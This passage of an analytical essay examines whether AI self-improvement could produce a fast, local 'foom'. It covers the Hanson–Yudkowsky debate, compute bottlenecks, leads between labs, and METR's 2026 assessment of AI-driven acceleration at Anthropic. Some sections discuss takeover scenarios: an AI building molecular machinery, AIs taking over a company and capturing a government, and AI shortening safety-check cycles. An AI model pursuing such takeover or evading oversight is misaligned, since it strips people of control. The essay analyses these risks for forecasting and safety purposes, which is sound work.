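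In reply, they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their computing power was growing, and that an AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware might look for different ones. In 2013, Yudkowsky made the more general point that a rational agent looks for a way around an obstacle, unlike uranium, which doesn't push the control rod back out of the reactor. That is a good reason not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent, but it doesn't show that there is always a way around them or that finding one takes only days.

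### Can researchers replace experiments?

Laboratories use computing power for experiments as well as for final products. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A million AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips, or they might design experiments so well that they needed far fewer experiments.

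Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which is closer to the truth by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, thinking can largely make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power limits research effort, however many researchers there are. For example, if the two inputs start out equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers only doubles research effort. An explosion would then require a negative β, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off without AI.

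Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour from 27 yearly observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that computing power and labour replace each other easily.

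They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models, not just raw computing power. Those models kept growing, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies didn't replace experiments with people. Under this assumption, the estimate is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

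The same companies and years support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an input. The data can't show which conclusion is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was a third of training compute in every company and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took nine times as much computing power as final training runs. The assumption weakens the second result most, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate could be badly wrong.

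Even with enough chips, a million researchers may not be able to work at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers can do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and learn from one round before starting the next. In Jones's equation, by contrast, research can go as fast as anyone likes if L is large enough.

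Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort people and machines can use at once. Better tools, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the earlier results still hold. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, there is no explosion, although automation could still raise the growth rate. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model, but not sufficient. Hardly anyone has measured how fast the ceiling rises.

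All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips. In practice, better AI earns money, and the money buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with the feedback in research. Feedback loops that are each too weak to cause an explosion can together cause one. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of research in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. The paper also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

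The economic loop makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but it is unlikely to produce foom. Factories, power stations and data centres take time to build, and a project that depends on them has to trade with the rest of the world. Foom needs the software-only loop, which is also the most vulnerable to a shortage of experiments.

### The estimate for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether AI development already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They rewrote the condition as a product of three numbers, which must be above 1:

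(return to research) × (effect of ability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on ability)

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both are assumed to triple every year, which makes the return 1. Ability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The effect of algorithms on ability is about 6.5 on this index, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the product to exceed 1, each point must make research at least 15 per cent more productive, so an improvement that doubles algorithmic efficiency must at least double research effort.

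Nobody has a good measurement of the remaining number, the effect of ability on research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50 per cent, about half of what the condition requires. To meet the condition, the staff would have needed to be roughly ten times as productive.

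This calculation is fragile because the fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. The figure also refers to a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and to engineers' work rather than to research as a whole. A lower figure would put AI further below the threshold.

Other corrections would have the opposite effect. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, and Cunningham and colleagues list one of a tenfold improvement each year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research becomes about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7, so the estimated 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown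 a hundredfold in six months.

An average can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing. So the calculation is weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration over the period as a whole, and it is of little use for predicting 2027. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

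### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next model. The bottom of the fraction, σ (sigma), is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. Having R above 1 is the same condition as having a total elasticity above 1 when the loop has no delay and ability is measured as the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

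Burtsev's model helps explain how rapid progress differs from self-sustaining acceleration. In the simplest version, more money, staff or chips speed up progress without changing R. One laboratory can therefore advance very quickly with an R of 0.7, while another that has already passed 1 looks no different from before, because amplification is weak near the threshold. The slope of a benchmark chart can't prove whether a laboratory has crossed it. To tell, an observer would have to know how much each generation of AI contributes to the next and how much harder the work has become, and most of those figures are inside the companies.

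The model also includes the delay that made Fermi's reactor controllable. An improvement speeds up research only after developers have built it into a new AI model, tested it and put it to use. This cycle limits the speed of amplification, however fast the research becomes. If R is 1.5 and the cycle takes six months, the extra progress from an improvement takes at least about ten months to double. With a one-week cycle, it could double in twelve days. For foom to happen through this loop, AI would have to shorten the whole cycle, including the training runs and any safety checks that people insist on. Developers and regulators could therefore slow an explosion without stopping research, as long as they control the cycle.

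An explosion can also end by itself. As a line of research approaches its limits, σ rises and R eventually falls below 1. Whether this happens before or after AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful depends on how far away those limits are, which can't be derived from the model. A new kind of architecture could push the limits back and start the process again.

R can apply to a group of laboratories as well as to a single one. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, neither can sustain an acceleration alone. But if each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, R for the pair is 1.1, and they can sustain an acceleration together. A laboratory that cut itself off to protect its lead would fall back to 0.7.

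## Whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world

If laboratories speed up by learning from one another, a project trying to outgrow the others has to do without their help. Hanson finds this the least plausible part of foom. In November 2008, early in his debate with Yudkowsky, he asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

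Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had picked the right technology and foreseen much of the detail, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

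Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong comparison. A mouse helps people work without changing their brains, and he was thinking of changes more like a bigger prefrontal cortex.

### Apes, insights and leaks

Yudkowsky's main precedent for a local takeoff was the human species, which pulled far ahead of chimpanzees despite sharing about 95 per cent of their DNA. In one of his posts, an imaginary sceptic who has never seen a civilisation argues that early humans can't pull ahead. Most of the evolution that produced their brains also produced chimpanzee brains, the sceptic reasons, so chimpanzees should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. Yudkowsky guessed that humans pulled ahead through a cascade. Modelling other minds may have helped our ancestors to model their own, which made language possible. Language would then have led to politics, and so to stronger selection for outwitting others.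 Chimpanzees never took the first of these steps, although no single step had to be very large.

Yudkowsky expected AI to have two further advantages. One was insight, meaning knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Programmers with an insight into intelligence might suddenly get ahead of those without it, and so might an AI that became able to do AI theory. The other was freedom to rewrite itself. People have invented everything from farming to computers with roughly the same brains, but an AI that designs a better way of storing memories can start using it. He thought such a process would almost certainly either fizzle out or explode, because only an exact rate of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace humans find normal. This claim was too strong, since in models of AI research the acceleration can also last for years.

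Hanson responded well to the ape example by pointing out that chimpanzees couldn't acquire the innovations in human brains, because useful genes hardly ever cross between species. Among humans, innovations spread through both genes and imitation, which limits how far ahead the first people to have one can get. He asked why an AI's innovations wouldn't spread to other AIs in the same way, and said this was the key point he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue.

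Yudkowsky replied that AIs would be incompatible. In 2008, AI researchers sometimes shared raw data, but hardly any program used what another program had learned. Even two AIs with identical code that both saw an apple for the first time would form their own concepts of it, and would need a special language to exchange them. Passing source code improvements to an AI with a different design would be even harder. An AI clever enough to translate these improvements would already be able to do AI research, so by then the explosion would have started.

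He added that sharing among AIs wouldn't save humans, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. That is a serious worry about AIs as a group outgrowing people, but it gives no reason to expect one AI to outgrow all the others.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many different designs and then converge on a few standards, and those who stick with odd designs fall behind. He thought history supported him. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Hanson's *A History of Foom* (2013), a post collected in *Our Future*, proposes that each of the great accelerations in human growth came from a better way of sharing innovations. Culture let people copy one another's behaviour, trade routes carried seeds and domestic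 animals, and networks of specialists spread the methods behind the Industrial Revolution.

Three cases are a small sample, and each has other possible explanations. The pattern is also less reassuring than it looks, because copies of one AI could share a discovery almost instantly, while contracts, secrecy and pride slow sharing between separate companies. If sharing drives growth, a very large AI project might have a better internal economy than the world outside it.

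### What deep learning did to both sides

The argument about sharing rested on a disagreement about what makes a mind capable. Hanson stressed content, meaning everything a system has learned that helps it think, while Yudkowsky stressed architecture, the design that lets it learn.

Both drew on the work of Douglas Lenat, whose 1980s program EURISKO could change some of its own rules. Lenat later decided that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, so he started Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this reasonable, and noted that if architecture is overrated, a new architecture is a less plausible route to foom. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. He argued that New York works because of countless details that nobody fully understands, so nobody fears that a brilliant theory of cities will let one city take over the world. A year later he complained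 that "intelligence" in these arguments meant little more than "betterness", and he doubted that anyone would discover a grand theory of how to be better at everything.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, because replacing its English words with random strings of letters would leave hardly anything to connect it with the world. He wanted to understand intelligence before building it. When an acquaintance asked whether he used neural networks, he answered "emphatically not". He considered it a defect that nobody knew how the networks solved problems.

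Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, fits neither of their views well. Hanson was wrong about how AI would acquire its content. He had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Modern language models are much closer to that approach than to Cyc, because developers train a fairly simple network to predict text, without anyone typing in facts about the world. But Hanson was right that content is important. He wrote in 2008 that AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models do so by training on much of the text that people have ever put online.

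Yudkowsky was right that general methods would beat hand-written knowledge. He also predicted that an AI able to replace people in one demanding job would be able to learn many others, and he rejected the idea of an economy of narrow specialists trading skills. Today's general-purpose models fit his prediction better than Hanson's. However, they are neural networks that nobody fully understands, and they were built mostly by companies with thousands of employees and enormous computing budgets, rather than by a small team with a deep theory of intelligence.

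Yudkowsky's argument about incompatibility has aged worst. In 2008 he could say that no programmer bought ready-made cognitive content, but programmers now do so every day. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Google's competitors adopted it. Anyone can now download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and adapt it to a new purpose. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, even if their designs differ.

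He also named some outcomes that his analysis ruled out. In one, the AI does little to modify itself. Programmers push it to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly. Progress in mathematics and programming up to late 2026 looks a good deal like this. His defenders can say that the models are still worse than people at other things, or that the explosion is only now beginning. Either may be true, but the climb through the human range has taken years and happened at several companies at once.

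### How often technology jumps

Hanson restated his objection in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argued that to take over the world, a project must improve its software faster than everyone else combined, while they are also trying as hard as they can. If better software makes it easier to write better software, that helps people outside the project nearly as much as those inside. The project could isolate itself, but then it would lose the income from selling its innovations. Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry, but industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

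The point about income is weaker now than it was in 2014, because a company can keep a model and the methods behind it secret and still earn income by selling the model's answers over the internet.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson considered lumpiness in tasks rather than in innovation. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each too narrow to be a threat. Critics replied that a single system trained on a whole task usually outperforms one that engineers assemble from parts. Hanson compared these critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies. Economists have since found that firms grow when tasks need close coordination, and that smaller firms otherwise tend to be more efficient. The critics have been closer to right about the design of AI, since one model now translates, writes programs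 and answers medical questions. But several companies each have such a model, so combining many tasks in one system makes that system more dangerous without making any one company dominant.

Hanson has also said that two very big lumps of progress in a row would change his mind. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he proposed checking whether citations in recent AI research were unusually concentrated in a few papers. Citations are only a rough guide to a discovery's value, and the test leaves out secret work. It also wouldn't distinguish big discoveries from exclusive ones. For example, the transformer was a very big discovery, but Google published it and so gained no lasting monopoly from it.

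AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* approaches the question through the history of technology. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level past trends predict. The size of the jump is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken to achieve the same improvement. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new machine suddenly added fifty, that would be a jump of about fifty years. AI Impacts considers the base rate of large jumps "extremely low" and hasn't found a convincing argument that AI will be an exception, though it regards the matter as open.

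This is good evidence against assuming a jump, but only moderate evidence against foom. The count depends on which measures the researchers choose and how they extend the old trends. A low base rate also can't rule out an exceptional case, and advocates of foom believe AI is one. On the other hand, even a huge jump needn't lead to domination, since the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and didn't take over the world.

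Christiano argued that jumps should be rare because whoever can build something impressive this year could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, and it would still have been worth having. By the same reasoning, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. He said the apes were a different case because evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, so easy improvements went unused until they happened to help our ancestors survive. Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, likens this to a company that makes excellent products for years before its managers think to open a sales department. Sales then shoot up, but only because the managers had overlooked something obvious. AI companies are looking for useful abilities, so they should leave fewer such gaps.

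In 2021 Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean five days rather than five years, because feedback can change abruptly at a threshold, as it does in a nuclear reactor. He also said that the Wright brothers hadn't just enlarged an earlier aeroplane that failed to fly, and that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had been a leap over its predecessors. Alexander added a comparison of timescales that supports Yudkowsky's view. The seven million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees are about 1.4 per cent of the time since animals diversified in the Cambrian period. The same share of the history of AI, counting from 1955, is about one year.

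In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky seemed to be overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo was. He also thought that such jumps happen where few people have worked on the intermediate steps, so they should become rarer once AI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. Investment has since reached that level. Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one bet, about whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by about the mid-2020s. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did, and AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky, but it is better evidence about the pace of progress than about jumps.

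The most useful part of the 2021 exchange was about what to measure. Language models had improved steadily at predicting text, yet nobody could tell from that trend when a particular ability would appear. Yudkowsky therefore took little comfort in smooth curves and thought the world might end even while progress followed one. Christiano offered to make predictions about any other measure Yudkowsky proposed, such as money earned or jobs done.

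A sudden new ability matters for locality, though, only if rivals can't soon have it too. If a dangerous ability appears at some point on the smooth curve and the second-best project is three months behind, that project will gain the ability three months later unless the leader uses that time to stop it. Christiano's argument has a similar gap, since it implies that a slightly worse system came first but not that anyone other than the leader had it.

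### A lead without a jump

A project might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without a sudden leap in capability, as Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016).

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an argument of this kind. He assumed that the takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run ten to a hundred times faster. He thought that, since the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of all the others in technology could probably have conquered them. At that speed, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies today.

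The arithmetic is simple if all the projects follow the same path, one behind the other:

gap = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

The gap is the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead is a quarter of a doubling, so the leader is about 1.2 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead is three doublings, so the leader is eight times as capable.

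| Ability doubles every | Six months' lead | Three months' lead | One month's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.06 times |
| four months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| month | 64 times | 8 times | 2 times |
| week | 67 million times | 8,200 times | 20 times |

Foom requires one project to outweigh all the others together, so a factor of eight over the nearest rival is not enough by itself. Suppose there are five rivals, each three months behind, and that abilities can be added up like computing power. The leader then outweighs the five combined only if ability doubles at least once every 39 days or so. With more rivals or a shorter lead, growth would have to be faster. The table also shows that speed and locality are hard to separate, because at one doubling a week almost any lead in time becomes an enormous lead in ability.

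All this depends on the lead staying the same length. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had been wrong to assume it would, because he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. Suppose a project has thirty ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains ten ideas a month. The rival needs three months to catch up. If the pace rises to a hundred ideas a month, the same thirty ideas give a lead of only nine days, and the leader would need three hundred secret ideas to stay three months ahead.

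He compares two projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. This is the case where every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If 90 per cent of progress comes from public discoveries, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is then almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been during the twentieth century.

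The correction brings Kokotajlo much closer to Hanson, since it makes leaks and sharing decisive again. But he didn't give up the conclusion altogether. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano had agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could use advanced AI to gain control of the government through lobbying and activism. He usually imagined that AIs would already have taken over the company.

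Turning a lead in AI into power over other countries is harder than the table suggests. In a podcast interview by Luisa Rodriguez, two researchers discuss whether AI could let one country disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target, so an attacker could hardly ever be certain enough of success. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, beyond the reach of even a perfectly aimed strike. The researchers think a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders with their weapons is more plausible. But even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave fifty warheads out of a thousand. Those fifty might not deter an AI that didn't care how many people died, though it might still need the computers and power stations that the warheads could destroy.

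In 2008 Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on the same difficulty. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI could order custom proteins by post and use them to build molecular machinery. Hanson was struck that this required a week-old machine, which had done nothing visible except order some proteins, to know how to create a manufacturing industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky pointed out that ribosomes, the parts of cells that make proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories. This shows that such machinery is physically possible, but not that an AI could design and build a better version without many experiments, or before anybody noticed.

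### The distance between developers in 2026

At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released.

The close competition among leading AI companies supports Hanson and Christiano's view. Several companies have spent enormous sums looking for an advantage, and none has found one that kept rivals from catching up for long. One would expect this if progress consists of many improvements that leak or that rivals can find for themselves. But AI has only recently become useful enough to do much of the research, so the past few years are weak evidence of what will happen once AI does most of it.

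Open-weight models support Hanson's point about leaks more directly, since people with no connection to a leading laboratory can run models close to those its customers had a few months earlier. How much protection this gives depends on how fast AI improves. If open models are six months behind and ability doubles every year, the best closed models are about 1.4 times as capable as the best open ones. If ability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable, and people trying to defend themselves with open models would be in serious trouble.

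Unreleased models support Yudkowsky's and Kokotajlo's view. Rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use, and meanwhile its owner can use it for research. The more discoveries a laboratory keeps to itself, the closer it comes to Kokotajlo's case of two cars without wind, in which the leader stays the same amount of time ahead while the distance between the cars grows. If all the leading laboratories hold back models of similar strength, none of them gains on the others, but together they move further ahead of everyone else. If one of them has a much better model than the rest, outsiders won't be able to tell from the products on sale.

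## How far AI is already speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence so far on whether AI speeds up AI research. Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on computing power and staffing, and let it interview about fifteen employees. METR could not try the unreleased models itself.

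### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if a program or another language model can grade the result. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

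The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores on this index rose before and after October 2025, and the result depends a good deal on the method of comparison.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
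| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence too | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the top row is too narrow for most purposes. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another. Changing that assumption can move the estimated acceleration anywhere from 1.1× to 2.9×. METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so on the index alone, the acceleration could be anywhere in that range.

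Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two possible explanations from METR for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would give less reason to distrust the higher figure.

The released models alone could be read as showing one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and notes that including them raised an earlier estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. METR also thought the unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible. But Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and measuring from it makes later progress look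 faster.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The interviews were less conclusive. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

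Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redacted evidence isn't decisive either, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and the METR team was not unanimous.

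Anthropic's own analysis offers some support. In a private version of an August report, the company's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, although it thought this was more likely too high than too low. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because both draw on the same company's data.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

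If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled researchers' output, because progress also depends on other things. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI would have to multiply a researcher's output by about ten to double the pace. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

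Her calculation begins with the two sources of better models:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Suppose training compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress is three times as fast. If compute used to supply only a third of progress, the same reasoning makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to 2 to 3, because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.

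She then asks how much extra labour would produce that much extra algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and she uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute keeps following its previous trend, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

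Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner in a laboratory that advances faster. To hold the new pace, labour has to grow faster than before, and since hiring hasn't sped up to match, AI has to supply a larger uplift each month. She thinks the uplift needed after several months may be about tenfold, though she says substantially more or less is plausible.

A tenfold uplift speeds up research more than a tenfold increase in staff would, because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Cotra compares the uplift to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside.

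Small changes to the starting figure greatly change the result. The table repeats her first two steps for other values in METR's ranges. The calculations assume that training compute previously supplied between a third and a half of progress and that all of the acceleration comes from AI. They don't adjust for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace compared with before | Algorithmic progress required | Researcher uplift required |
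|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Even if Cotra's formulas are exactly right, METR's judgement is compatible with anything from a twofold to a twenty-fivefold uplift, because METR would not be surprised by an overall pace of either 1.3 or 3 times its baseline. Cotra also measures the doubling against the previous twelve months, whereas METR's baseline is the nineteen months from March 2024.

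The formula for combining labour and experiments is the weakest part of the calculation. It treats the two as moderately good substitutes, but Whitfill and Wu's estimates were consistent with both much better substitution and none at all. A smaller uplift would be enough if researchers could easily make do with fewer experiments. If they hardly could, no amount of extra labour would triple algorithmic progress, and something else must have contributed.

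Experiment compute is a likely candidate. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company whose researchers can test many more ideas has good reason to buy more chips for testing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80 per cent to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula close to Cotra's, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on experiment compute. Under this formula, tripling algorithmic progress takes an uplift of about seven if experiment compute keeps to its earlier trend, but only three if it grows in proportion to the uplift.

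This argument is based on the company's incentives. But if it is right, the software-only loop needed for foom is weaker than METR's headline suggests.

Cotra has one piece of supporting evidence. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A tenfold uplift would be close to what Cunningham and colleagues' calibration required for self-sustaining acceleration over sixteen points of the index, but Anthropic's models have since gained more points, which raises the requirement.

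### Anthropic's figures on code and experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, gives more detailed figures, with data up to May 2026. By then Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

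Anthropic says that eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Even if every line were as good as before, research would not go eight times as fast, because coding is only part of the work. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that half eight times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, the same work takes 56 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8. If coding took no time at all, the speed-up would still only be 2. Anthropic has already met a limit of this kind, as people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

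Cunningham and colleagues' calibration uses a fourfold gain, which was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR's research shows that developers can overestimate such gains.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing checks for correctness. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so they don't imply that a real training run would become 52 times as fast. But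 the comparisons between models and with people are sound. Claude went from useful to much better than an expert in under a year on a task with a clear goal and automatic scoring.

In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

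For the loop to run without people, AI would have to take over choosing what to work on. To study this, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and the idea from Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time.

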